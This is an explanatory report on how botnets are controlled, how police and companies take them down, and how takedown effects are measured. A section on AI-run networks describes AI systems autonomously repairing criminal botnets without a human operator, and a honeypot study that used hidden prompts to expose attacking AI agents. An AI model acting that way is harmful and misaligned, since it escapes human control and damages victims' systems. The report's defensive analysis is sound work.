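# Command-and-control infrastructure, takedowns by law enforcement, and what changes when an AI system is in control

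## How malicious networks are controlled and what a takedown does

A botnet is a set of computers or other devices that malware has placed under someone else's remote control. Each device is a bot, and the person or group in control is the operator. Owners usually do not know that their device is part of a botnet. Operators use botnets to steal passwords, send spam, install other malware such as ransomware (which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays), and flood a website with so much traffic that it fails, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Many operators make their money by renting the malware and its infrastructure to customers who commit these crimes, a business called malware as a service.

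Command and control, or C2, is the set of servers, addresses and messages through which infected computers, called bots, receive instructions from a criminal operator and return data. A takedown is a coordinated action to end the operator's control. Most takedowns aim at C2, because an infected computer is of little use to a criminal who cannot reach it. Takedowns have become routine. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the malware that gives criminals their first foothold in a victim's system, began in 2024. By November 2026 it had hit 17 kinds of malware, produced 47 arrest warrants and seized or frozen more than €270 million, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026). In June 2026 the campaign took down the infrastructure of StealC, a password stealer. The operators adapted and resumed operations, and police had to take down the new infrastructure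 in November.

### The path of a command

An operator who wants a botnet to download new malware usually puts the instruction on a server. The bots contact the server at intervals to collect it, rather than the operator contacting them, because home routers and company firewalls let connections out much more readily than in.

1. The operator enters the instruction in a control panel, a program that runs on a C2 server. StealC's customers bought an installer for such a panel and used the panel to build their own copies of the malware, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. Defenders can intervene here by arresting the operator, or by taking the money that pays for everything further down this list.
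2. The C2 server is usually a machine that the operator rents from a hosting company. The company can disconnect it, and police can seize it or copy its contents. Some operators prefer bulletproof hosting, which means a provider that ignores or resists complaints and police requests.
3. The bot has to find the server. Malware often contains a domain name for this purpose instead of a numerical internet address, since the operator can then move to another machine and point the same name at it. The company that sells the name is a registrar. The organisation that keeps the master list of all names under one ending, such as .com or .de, is a registry. Either can suspend the name, and a court can order them to hand it over.
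4. The bot's request passes through the victim's internet provider and then through other networks. Any of these can block or redirect traffic to an address that they know to be malicious.
5. The bot receives the instruction and carries it out. The remedy at this end is to remove the malware from the device.

In some networks, the bots instead compute new domain names by a rule (a domain generation algorithm), reach the server through addresses that change constantly (fast flux), or pass commands to one another without a central server (peer-to-peer control).

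### What each intervention leaves in place

Seizing the C2 servers cuts off commands close to their source. In 2010 Dutch police infiltrated the C2 servers of the Bredolab botnet, watched them for about a month, ordered their shutdown and issued a warrant for an Armenian suspected of running the botnet, who was arrested shortly afterwards. Within days other criminals had set up new C2 servers and regained contact with the bots. The Internet Governance Project, an academic policy group, pointed out at the time that the police had shut down the servers but not the botnet, because every infected machine was still running. Cutting C2, like anything else defenders do upstream of the victim's device, leaves the malware in place. A bot without an operator still tries to make contact, and may accept commands from anyone who can answer in the right form.

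A domain seizure takes away the name that bots use to find a server, but the server keeps running. According to *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012) from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, a seizure typically affects three services: the name's registration, the system that translates names into addresses, and WHOIS, the public record of who holds a name. According to a draft of ICANN's *Framework for Registry Operators to Respond to Security Threats*, a registry often begins by referring a malicious name to the registrar, which has the contract with the customer. This process is slower across borders. In an example from abuse.ch's *Sinkholes and Internet Hygiene*, defenders would need American authorities to act on a botnet's .com and .org names, Russian authorities on its .ru names and German authorities on its .de names. If even one name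 survives, the operator may be able to regain control of the bots.

Domain names matter more to some malware than to others. In November 2026 police took 218 domains but only 14 servers from Gootloader, which infected people through hacked websites. They took 102 servers from StealC and apparently no domains, according to the breakdown in Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

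Defenders who obtain a domain can switch it off or point it at a sinkhole, a server they run, so that the bots connect to them instead of the operator. They can also redirect bots by corrupting a peer-to-peer botnet's lists of members or changing the routing of internet traffic, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022). Each connection to a sinkhole reveals the internet address of an infection. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security uses these records to have internet providers notify their customers. The notice cannot identify the infected device and can give only an indication of its type and operating system, according to *BSI unterstützt Strafverfolgungsbehörden bei Operation Endgame 2.0*, and the owner still has to remove the malware. Someone must also keep the sinkhole running for as long as bots connect to it. If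 the defenders let the domain registration lapse, a criminal can register it again.

Internet providers can also drop traffic to a known C2 address, which engineers call blackholing. The block affects only the customers of providers that apply it, and the operator can move to a new address. At the time of the Bredolab case, the Dutch interior ministry was funding a private proposal to blackhole all C2 traffic. The Internet Governance Project objected that the plan would not shut down any botnets and would drive criminals towards peer-to-peer control, which was already in use.

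Removing the malware is the only intervention that changes the bot itself. In August 2023 the FBI gained access to the infrastructure of Qakbot, a botnet that many ransomware groups used to enter their victims' systems. The FBI redirected the bots' traffic to its own servers, which instructed the bots to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. It identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to have been infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the operation did not remove other malware from the same machines. Any malware that Qakbot had already installed therefore remained, and the uninstaller could not recover stolen passwords.

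An arrest removes a person who knows how the network works, but it leaves the servers, the bots and any colleague who has the passwords. It also requires a suspect whom police can reach. In 2025, American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow with leading the Qakbot group. They could pursue his money whether or not he ever stood trial, and they asked a court to forfeit more than $24 million in cryptocurrency that investigators had seized from him.

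Seizing money makes it harder to pay for new servers and staff, but the existing network keeps running. The reported sums are also easy to misread. In June 2026 authorities froze over €41 million in crypto assets connected with StealC and related malware, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). The German federal police, in BKA's *Operation Endgame mit weiterem Erfolg* (2026), said only that investigators had identified and marked the assets, which restricts their use. Marking alone does not transfer the assets to the state.

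### Who does what

National police and prosecutors search, seize and charge within their own borders, and two European Union agencies help them act on the same day. Eurojust, which supports cooperation among prosecutors, brought the authorities together to plan the June 2026 action and ran a channel for judicial follow-up during the week of the action. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the police work, shared information in real time and cross-checked findings on suspects, infrastructure and money, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

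Technology companies can see infected machines that police cannot, and they have engineers who know the malware. In the first two weeks of May 2026, Microsoft linked more than 140,000 infected computers to StealC and Amadey, malware that criminals often used alongside StealC. With the help of AI, its investigators found that the two shared infrastructure, although separate groups had developed them. Microsoft then sued the alleged operators and their customers together, and cut off criminals' control of over 18,000 victim computers. Help Net Security reported that researchers at IBM and the security company Proofpoint contributed information about a flaw they had found in StealC's control panel.

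Sometimes a company carries out the central technical step of a takedown. Sality was a peer-to-peer botnet that had been running since 2003. On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike sinkholed it, while American, Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities acted against its domains, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

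The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, does much of the work that remains after a takedown is announced. It turns sinkhole records and seized databases into reports that help national response teams and network owners find infected machines. It also runs the Registrar of Last Resort, which holds domains that defenders need to keep from criminals. According to the foundation's *News & Insights*, in 2020 the registrar helped deal with the millions of domains that bots in the Necurs spam network might have used to find their operator.

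### Three measures of success

Takedown announcements tend not to distinguish between three results: the network goes silent, it stays silent, and harm to victims falls. The first is the easiest to establish because defenders can observe whether bots still receive commands. Bredolab went silent for a few days. The June 2026 action silenced StealC but did not keep it silent, since its operators rebuilt and came under attack again in less than five months.

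Harm can continue after a botnet goes silent, because the people behind it can turn to other attacks. Prosecutors allege, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, that after the 2023 takedown Gallyamov and his associates carried on without a botnet, using "spam bomb" attacks to trick employees into granting access to company systems. They were allegedly still doing so in January 2025. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the inactivity of Qakbot bots in a sinkhole would have been quite a misleading guide to what the group was doing.

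Harm can also continue on the bots after a takedown. For the past eight years, Sality's main payload has been a program that watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaces them with the operator's, so that the victim's next payment goes to the operator. The program may not need further commands to keep stealing. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reported that bots could no longer receive new payloads, but that malware already on the machines remained active.

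Criminal activity can also move to another service, place or method, which is called displacement. After a security firm exposed in January 2026 how the Kimwolf botnet spread through household devices, its growth slowed somewhat, but several other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). A fair test of harm would count attacks or losses across all the competing networks before and after a takedown. Figures from afterwards are much harder to get than figures from before, which prosecutors sometimes have. In March 2026, for example, court documents attributed more than 200,000 DDoS attack commands to the Aisuru botnet and more than 90,000 to a competitor, JackSkid (U.S. Department of Justice, *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026).

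The size of a botnet is a poor measure of any of this. Dutch authorities put Bredolab at 30 million machines. The Internet Governance Project found at most 1.5 million in Microsoft's data, doubled that to allow for machines Microsoft could not see, and still got only a tenth of the official number. One likely cause is that internet providers reassign addresses, so one computer can appear under many addresses. The gap is even wider for Sality. Investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to it over its lifetime, CircleID reported, but CrowdStrike put the number of infected machines within the operator's reach at just over 15,000.

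### When an AI system does the operator's work

In every takedown described so far, the path started with a person or a group. An automated controller is an AI system that does the operator's work of directing, repairing and expanding a network without step-by-step human instruction. Three degrees of automation leave defenders with different options.

An AI system may help a human operator, for instance by writing malware or choosing targets, while the human makes the decisions. Commands then travel the same path as before, and defenders can intervene at the same points. An AI system may also run a network for a human who sets the aim and collects the proceeds. Police can still arrest that person and seize the money, but an arrest no longer guarantees that repairs stop, since the AI system might keep replacing servers after its owner is jailed. An AI system may also act without any human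 operator, which leaves nobody to arrest. Seizing its money could still matter if it has to pay for its servers, and defenders can still act against the servers, domains, routes and bots.

Automation also adds an AI model to the path. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on its provider's servers, the provider can cut off access. No provider can switch off copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so defenders have to find the machine running it, much as they would a C2 server.

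There is less evidence of AI acting on its own in attacks than of AI helping human attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in November 2025 and gave it the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale. Anthropic expects the dangerous actors to be distinguished by their scaffolding, the code around a model that lets it chain the stages of an attack with little human direction. Such tools are in circulation. Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* (2026) reported in November 2026 on daily scans for exposed copies of 15 autonomous attack frameworks. An exposed copy is evidence that someone has installed the tool, but much weaker evidence of how they use it.

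*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) used decoy servers containing hidden text designed to make a language model reveal itself, and found 8 potential AI agents among 8.1 million attack attempts. That figure is too old to indicate how common such agents are now. The decoys can also catch only an AI system that breaks into a server, so they would miss one that keeps a botnet running after police have taken its servers. The evidence for AI that runs a network on someone's behalf is therefore more indirect. For AI with no operator, it comes mainly from laboratory experiments and a small number of incidents, none of which amounts to a botnet of the kind that police have had to dismantle.

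## What malware analysis shows about surviving the loss of servers

A botnet can survive the loss of its servers if its bots have another way to find the operator. Every copy of the malware must contain this backup method, so researchers who capture a copy can often work out what the bots will do next. They run it on an isolated machine and record which addresses it contacts, then read the code to learn what it would do in situations that have not come up yet, such as when a server stops answering. A seized server also reveals the operator's side of the business, including the customers, the records on each bot and the program that assigns work to the bots.

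### Cutwail from the inside

*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes how researchers obtained data from the servers behind Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. They searched the records of Anubis, a system that ran tens of thousands of malware samples a day, and identified 30 Cutwail control servers by how they communicated. They then sent their evidence to the companies hosting those servers. More than 20 of the servers went offline, and some of the companies gave the researchers access to the servers' contents. By August 2010 the researchers had the contents of 16 servers, including 2.35 terabytes of data, the botnet's source code and a manual for its operators.

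The records went back to June 2009. Since then, the bots had tried to send 1.7 trillion emails, and the recipients' mail servers had accepted about 30% of them. The operator's database did not show how many bots there were, because each server numbered its bots as they arrived. A bot might report to several servers, and some got a new number every time they connected. The researchers counted internet addresses instead, and found about 121,000 online on an average day and 2.5 million over the whole period. A takedown announcement could have given either figure as the size of the botnet.

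Saito and Stringhini (2015), in *Master of Puppets*, later studied the 13,904 lines of source code and ran their own Cutwail server on an isolated network, with imitation bots connected to it. They found that the server accepted any identity number a bot gave, so an imitation bot could report, in a real bot's name, that mail providers had blacklisted it. The operator would then have to either act on such reports and discard working bots, or ignore them and keep bots that really were blacklisted. They ran the experiment only in the laboratory, and an operator who saw a sudden wave of bad reports might well have suspected interference. Still, this kind of weakness is hard to find without the server's code.

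### Fixed servers and fast flux

Cutwail used one of the simplest methods of finding its servers. A separate program called Pushdo infected the machine, installed Cutwail and gave it a list of the servers' numerical addresses. Fixed servers are easy to set up, and they collect all the statistics in one place, which suits an operator who rents the botnet out. But defenders can get the list from one captured bot. John, Moshchuk and colleagues (2009) ran spam bots for *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* and found that these also located their servers by simple methods. They argued that finding and shutting down those servers efficiently would disrupt much of the spam then in circulation.

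The Cutwail botnet survived repeated disruptions. Defenders disrupted it when two hosting companies, McColo and 3FN, went offline in 2008 and 2009, and again in 2010, when the security company FireEye reduced spam levels for several weeks. Cutwail was still sending billions of emails a month when Stone-Gross and colleagues studied it.

One reason may be that bots were cheap. Sellers on Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers that the researchers had copied, charged about $13 per thousand infected machines in Asia and $125 in the United States. At those prices, 121,000 bots cost between $1,600 and $15,000. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the Cutwail group had made $1.7 million to $4.2 million from its spam services since June 2009. A group with that income could afford to start again after losing its servers and most of its bots.

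If malware contains a domain name instead of fixed addresses, its operator can use fast flux, which researchers first reported in 2007. The operator changes the addresses behind the name every few minutes, and each address belongs to a bot that only relays traffic to the real server. A defender who blocks one address blocks only one victim's computer, and the real server's address does not appear in the public records for the name. In double flux, a more elaborate form, the operator also rotates the machines that answer queries about the name.

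This technique requires many bots that are online and reachable at any moment, and people switch their home computers off without warning. Defenders have mainly targeted the domain name, because it stays the same throughout. When a registrar or registry suspends the name, all the relays become useless at once. Defenders have to show more than rapidly changing addresses, though, because the networks that deliver web pages for legitimate companies also rotate theirs.

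### Domain generation algorithms

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) keeps malware from depending on one domain name. The malware computes a new list of names, typically from the date. The operator runs the same algorithm, registers one or a few of the names in advance, and waits for the bots to try them. If a registry suspends a name, the operator can register another from the next list.

Every copy of the malware contains the rule, so defenders who extract it can compute future names and register them before the operator does. FireEye did this in November 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet that had lost its control servers when McColo went offline. The operators could not reach their bots for about two weeks. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reports that FireEye then ran out of money for registrations and the operators regained control. The study, written for the US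 Department of Homeland Security, is based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought Conficker, the next big DGA botnet.

That botnet was Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads between machines by itself) that appeared in November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, on the millions of machines whose owners had not installed the fix. Its author changed the DGA as defenders responded.

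| Version | First seen | Names generated per day | Top-level domains | How often a bot went through its list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Every 3 hours |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Every 2 hours |
| C | Early 2009 | 50,000, of which each bot tried 500 | 110 | Once a day |

In *Conficker C Analysis*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) worked out the figures for version C (Microsoft called it D) from the code. The malware used 116 domain endings, which some other accounts call top-level domains, but several of them, such as co.uk and co.nz, are subdivisions of a country's domain. Symantec found that each infected machine drew its own random set of 500 names.

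Suppose the operator registers one name from each day's list and defenders fail to stop it. A bot tries 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so it has a 1% daily chance of finding the registered one. Over 30 days, the chance that it misses every time is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the operator has about a 26% chance of reaching it at least once. This assumes that the bot gets through all 500 names every day. In tests that could take more than four hours, so a bot on a computer that is on for only an hour each evening would have a lower chance.

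The 1% chance applies to every bot, so with a million bots, the operator can use one name to reach about 10,000 of them on the first day. To prevent this, defenders have to block all 50,000 names. If they blocked 99.9% of them, 50 names would remain. An operator who found and registered all 50 would reach a given bot that same day with a probability of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

Bots with version A or B tried all 250 names, so a single name that the defenders missed could reach practically every bot online that day. In version C, the author gave up about 99% of that reach per name to make blocking harder.

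### How the Conficker Working Group responded

At first the defence depended largely on one small company, Support Intelligence, which was registering 500 of Conficker's domain names a day, mostly at its own expense, and pointing them at sinkholes. In early February 2009, people from ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft, several security groups and the companies running .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta and organised what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees for the names. Researchers generated the lists, and the registries blocked the names before anyone could buy them. China's registry, whose cooperation the group had worried about, agreed quickly.

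The malware's author seems to have been watching the group, because version C appeared within weeks of its public announcement. Version C would start using its 50,000 names on 1 April, which left the group less than three weeks to bring in more than 100 national registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency effort with all of them, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and even a day's delay was serious because the list changed daily. Generated names also sometimes matched real websites. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines were due to contact it on 13 March. A security company published a warning on 2 March, and the airline prevented the problem by redirecting the name to one of the group's sinkholes.

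Meanwhile, missing even one name could let more bots running the older versions upgrade to version C, as happened when the group failed to register one name on 10 March and another on 17 March. The Rendon Group calls these the only known slips, but Porras and colleagues date the first upgrades to 4 March and report that those also came through generated names, so the group had probably missed at least one name earlier.

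According to InternetNews' *Conficker*, defenders had blocked 300,000 names with hours to go before 1 April. The Rendon Group reports that they had blocked every name, which seems inconsistent with its own account of registries that said their national rules did not allow blocking. The day passed quietly, and no update reached the bots through the names. About a week later, an update reached them by another route, because version C could also pass files directly from bot to bot. The author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some members of the group came to suspect that the 50,000 names had been a decoy to use up their time.

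The blocking kept the malware's author from using the names to reach most infected machines, which still had version A or B and lacked version C's peer-to-peer channel. An October 2009 estimate put all infections at about seven million. But the work remained demanding. By mid-2010 the group had blocked several million names, and some national registries had said they would stop helping with version C. Piscitello (2010) concluded in *Conficker Summary and Review*, ICANN's own account, that blocking names does not scale. The malware's author could multiply the names by changing the code, while defenders had to recruit another registry for each new top-level domain.

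### Why defenders could not issue their own commands

The working group received connections from millions of bots but could not instruct any of them to uninstall the malware. This would have been possible with some botnets. Researchers took over Torpig, another botnet with a DGA, by registering domain names that its bots were about to try. They sent the correct reply, and the bots accepted their server as genuine.

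Conficker's author prevented this with digital signatures. The author signs each new file with a secret private key. Every bot contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If defenders send their own file or alter one of the author's, the check fails and the bot discards the file. According to Symantec, nobody could take over the botnet without the private key.

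Porras and colleagues found that the check covered every route by which a bot accepted new code, including file exchanges between bots. Version B used a hash function called MD6 to condense each file into a short fingerprint, which Conficker's author then signed. MD6 was only weeks old, and its published code contained a bug that might have offered a way around the check. The researchers confirmed that Conficker had the same bug, but also that nobody could use it to take control of the bots. The author repaired it in version C with the same fix that MD6's designers had made.

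Encryption without signatures protects an operator much less. Cutwail used the same shared key to encrypt and decrypt its traffic. Every bot had to contain that key, so anyone who reverse-engineered a bot could imitate one.

The weak point of signatures is the person or machine that holds the private key. Police who obtain the key can sign any command they like, and an operator who loses it loses control of the bots. Defenders can still block a bot's connections or clean the machine, but signatures prevent them from using a sinkhole to clean every machine at once.

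### Peer-to-peer control

A botnet with peer-to-peer control has no central server whose loss would cut the operator off from the bots. In Conficker C, each bot scanned the internet for other infected machines and could exchange files with them. An operator could put a signed file on some of the bots and rely on them to spread it to the rest. The malware also contained no starting list of other bots that defenders could have extracted and used.

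Operators give up speed and oversight in return. A command takes time to spread, no single machine can observe the whole network, and home routers often refuse incoming connections, so many bots can fetch files but not offer them. Bots also have to communicate with unfamiliar machines, so defenders can join the network with machines that imitate bots. Defenders can then map the network's members and, in some designs, give the bots false lists of peers until the bots can find only the defenders' machines. If the commands are signed, this isolates the bots without giving the defenders control of them.

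Conficker's search for peers also exposed infected machines, because the scanning produced unusual traffic. Porras and colleagues released a free tool that recognised this traffic. By 30 March 2009, researchers at the Honeynet Project, a volunteer security group, had found a way to identify an infected machine over the network, and the makers of several widely used scanners quickly added it. A company could then search its whole network for Conficker without inspecting each computer. This was probably more useful to an ordinary network administrator than blocking domain names in a distant country.

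### Backup channels on public services

Some malware has a fallback on a service that defenders are reluctant to block. If the usual server stops responding, the bot checks a particular social media profile, shared document or public blockchain entry for the address of a new one. Courts will not seize a major social network because of one botnet, and the fallback channel costs the operator almost nothing and looks like ordinary web traffic.

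However, the company that runs the service can delete the account once someone tells it which one the malware reads, and it may have records of who opened the account. It doesn't need a registry's help or a list of future domain names. Nobody can delete a blockchain entry this way, but the entry is public, so defenders who have analysed the malware can read each new server address as soon as the bots can.

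Conficker shows that malware's dependence on other people's services is a weakness if defenders can cut those services off, although it did not use them to carry commands. Version A downloaded a file from a small outside website to work out which country a machine was in. Security researchers got access to the file shut off, which may have slowed the early spread, and version B came with the file built in. Version C got the current date from any of several dozen popular websites, including Yahoo and YouTube, and defenders could not have cut off all of them.

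### Suppliers that many networks share

Operators rent much of what their networks depend on. Spamdot.biz had separate sections for hosting companies, proxies, email address lists and botnets. Renting reduces the work and specialist knowledge an operator needs, but many networks can fail together if they depend on the same supplier.

Bulletproof hosting, the oldest example, relies on hosts that ignore complaints. This avoids what happened to Cutwail in 2010, when most of its known servers went offline after researchers wrote to the hosting companies. But it also gathers criminals in one place. When McColo, a bulletproof host, was shut down in 2008, both Srizbi and Cutwail were hit. Both recovered. Srizbi's operators regained control after about two weeks through domain names the botnet generated, once FireEye could no longer afford to keep registering them.

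Malware as a service similarly concentrates risk. Cutwail's customers got a web interface in Russian or English, a manual and a support team. The researchers found the same set of accounts in every database and concluded that one core group had set up the servers and rented them out. They identified nine customers, whose campaigns ranged from phishing to diplomas and Russian real estate. Shutting down the shared servers could interrupt all of these campaigns at once. It also hurt the distribution of at least one other botnet, Bredolab, which criminals spread through Cutwail's spam.

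Cutwail's operators were customers as well. Only one of the servers also ran Pushdo, the program that infected machines, which suggests that most of the operators paid other groups for new infections. Taking down an installer like Pushdo can therefore cut off the supply of new bots to the botnets that buy from it. How fast those botnets shrink depends on how quickly they lose the bots they already have. Spammers on the forum complained that they sometimes lost half their bots in a day, and at that rate less than 1% would be left after a week. But Cutwail's databases show average bot lifespans of 8 to 168 days, depending on the customer, so a botnet that loses its supplier may have weeks or months to find another.

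Residential proxy networks sell addresses with a clean reputation, which spammers use up quickly. Within three hours of coming online, 46% of Cutwail's bots were on at least one blacklist, and after about 18 hours 90% were. A proxy service keeps supplying fresh household addresses, and a website that blocks them risks turning away ordinary customers. However, the connection is unreliable for the criminal, and the provider can keep records of its use. The provider also has to run servers that assign customers to devices. If those servers go down, all customers lose access at the same time, although the proxy software stays on the devices. Other criminals may also want the same devices, as the spread of Kimwolf through household equipment showed.

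An AI system that repaired a botnet would have to deal with these suppliers as well, unless it ran everything on hijacked machines.

### Cutwail came back and Conficker did not

Conficker's code made it look far harder to defeat than Cutwail, but its author released no new version after April 2009. Conficker had signed updates, tens of thousands of possible meeting points a day and a peer-to-peer channel that had delivered an update despite the largest defensive effort of its time. Millions of machines were still infected, but as far as the working group could tell when the Rendon Group interviewed its members, the author had not tried to send the bots any further instructions either. Version C, which had the strongest protection, shrank from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 that December. Cutwail, which used a list of fixed addresses, had recovered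 from three disruptions by 2010.

Malware analysis cannot explain this difference. Members of the working group wondered whether the publicity had frightened Conficker's author off, or whether the author was waiting for someone to rent the botnet, but they never found out. Cutwail's operators had paying customers and a support team, and each week offline cost them money. Stone-Gross and colleagues learned this from the seized databases and the spammers' forum, and nothing in a captured bot would have revealed it.

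## What measurement studies find about the effect of takedowns

Malware analysis can show how a botnet might survive a takedown. To measure a takedown's actual effect, researchers count something the network produces, such as spam, malware downloads or attacks, before and after the action. The comparison is difficult because the counts would have changed even without the takedown.

### How researchers estimate an effect

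Researchers start with a series, such as the number of DDoS attacks per week, that begins well before the takedown and continues well after it. They estimate what the series would have looked like without the takedown. Some use the average of the preceding weeks. Others fit a model that accounts for the long-term trend and the time of year, and test whether values after the takedown fall below its predictions. This is called interrupted time series analysis.

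A comparison with something the intervention did not affect is more convincing. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier research. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought search advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. For six months, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on other countries kept rising. Most other changes in the market would have affected those countries too, so the advertisements are the most likely explanation. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

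Takedowns rarely let researchers compare affected countries with unaffected ones, because a botnet operates in many countries and police try to shut all of it down on the same day.

Researchers also have to look for displacement, the movement of attacks to other services. Suppose a seized service used to carry out 1,000 attacks a week, and its competitors carry out 800 more a week once it is gone. Researchers who tracked only the seized service would conclude that the takedown was a complete success, although victims suffered only 200 fewer attacks a week.

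### Whether takedowns reached all of a botnet's domains

A takedown can fail because defenders did not know some of the domain names that the bots used. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) presents rza, a system that searches for such names, both to review past takedowns and to plan new ones.

The system starts from the names that defenders already know. It uses historical records from a large North American internet provider to look up which internet addresses those names pointed to in the week before the takedown, then finds every other name that pointed to the same addresses. An operator who abandons a name often keeps the server, because servers cost more than names. Since one server can also host many innocent websites, the system removes the 10,000 most popular sites and sorts the remaining names by the evidence against them, such as contact from known malware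 or a poor score in a system that rates how likely a name is to be malicious.

It also runs captured malware while making the malware's domains or servers appear to be gone. Each test runs once for a set time and once for twice as long. If the longer run produces many more new domain names, the malware probably has a DGA. If it produces many more new IP addresses, the malware probably uses peer-to-peer control. If both runs produce the same few extra names, the malware has a fixed list of backups. The method correctly classified 97% of 595 samples whose backup plans the researchers already knew.

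Nadji and colleagues reviewed a takedown by comparing the typical daily number of lookups for the domain names rza had found with the number for the names in the takedown. A ratio of 4 means rza's names received four times as many lookups. A ratio of 1 or less suggests that defenders had covered the traffic in that category.

| Takedown | Date | Names that known malware contacted | Names with a poor reputation | All names at the same addresses |
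| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelihos, a spam botnet | September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| A botnet built with the Zeus malware kit | March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| 3322.org, a domain used by the Nitol botnet | September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 654.9 |

Microsoft took control of the whole 3322.org domain and redirected the malicious names under it, but the takedown missed many suspicious names elsewhere that pointed to the same servers. After the Kelihos takedown, lookups for the botnet's known names stopped at once, but its malware had a peer-to-peer backup, and new variants appeared soon afterwards.

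The Zeus result is less certain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a second database of historical records, the ratio for names with a poor reputation was 1.0 instead of 3.9. They describe the two databases as largely consistent, but the first suggests that the takedown missed most of the suspicious traffic and the second suggests that it missed almost none. More generally, the ratios measure only what a takedown missed, and one that reached every name might still have done little to reduce spam or theft.

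Nadji and colleagues also applied rza to 45 active botnets that the security company Damballa was tracking in April 2013. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. The paper describes all 42 as having no contingency plan, but its detailed results list extra domain names for 17 of them, which defenders would also have to take. Of the other three, two had a DGA and one used peer-to-peer control. The survey is too old to show how common such backups are now, but it suggests that Conficker's elaborate defences were unusual for their time.

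### What malware operators did afterwards

Operators can also rebuild after a takedown with new domain names and servers. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) looked for this in download records voluntarily shared by 12 million users of Symantec's security products. The records covered 81.5 million downloads, collected one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016, and showed which server each file came from and which program fetched it. The researchers tracked three malware operations that authorities targeted in autumn 2015.

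Authorities ran a sinkholing and disinfection campaign against Dridex, malware that stole banking credentials, from 9 October to 8 December 2015. The number of servers delivering Dridex still grew throughout the campaign and peaked around the end of the following February. Growth was particularly strong on servers in the United States, which had led the action with Britain. Ife and colleagues suggest that this may have been what criminologists call defiance, in which offenders respond to a punishment they consider unjust by committing more crime.

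The growth may instead have been a recovery from earlier actions. Police had arrested one of the operators in August, and the NCA had run a sinkhole in September. The records begin on 1 October, so they contain only two days of observations from before the campaign. The October campaign may also have targeted the servers that controlled infected machines, whereas the records cover the servers that infected new ones.

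Dorkbot stole data and installed other malware. After authorities seized and sinkholed part of its infrastructure around 3 December, the number of delivery servers fell sharply but briefly, and downloads hardly changed. Dorkbot's main server moved from Poland to France later that month, but the operation had already moved from a German domain to the Polish server in November, and it kept changing servers until the following summer. The move to France may therefore not have been displacement caused by the takedown, though a study with only a few weeks of data could easily have concluded that it was.

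Upatre mainly served to install Dyre, another banking trojan. Police in Moscow arrested Dyre's operators around 18 November 2015, and Upatre's downloads and server use fell over the next few weeks. In April 2016 Upatre switched from spreading largely through email services to relying on a file-hosting site and on Russian domains that an algorithm had probably generated. The researchers counted 139 such domains on one day. This change is better evidence of displacement, although it came five months after the arrests and the police had targeted Dyre rather than Upatre.

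Ife and colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledge that they can only speculate about causes. A 2015 study of spam by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues comes closer to estimating cause and effect. They modelled how past botnet takedowns affected spam levels and found that most helped in the short term but few had a long-term impact. Even takedowns that worked globally often made matters worse in particular regions or countries. According to Ife and colleagues, the study modelled the spam from each internet provider separately and found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that those including a seizure had the most lasting effect.

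The Symantec records give this last point only mixed support. Upatre declined after a seizure and arrests, but Dorkbot's downloads hardly changed after a seizure.

### The 2018 seizures of attack-for-hire websites

The best-measured takedowns are those of booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Researchers can observe the attacks from many places on the internet, and most booters publish a count of their attacks to attract customers.

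Many booters use reflection. They send small requests to misconfigured servers, called reflectors, with the victim's address forged as the sender. The reflectors then send much larger replies to the victim. Such a booter needs a website where customers place orders, machines that send the requests, and reflectors that belong to other people. Seizing the website's domain name directly affects only the website.

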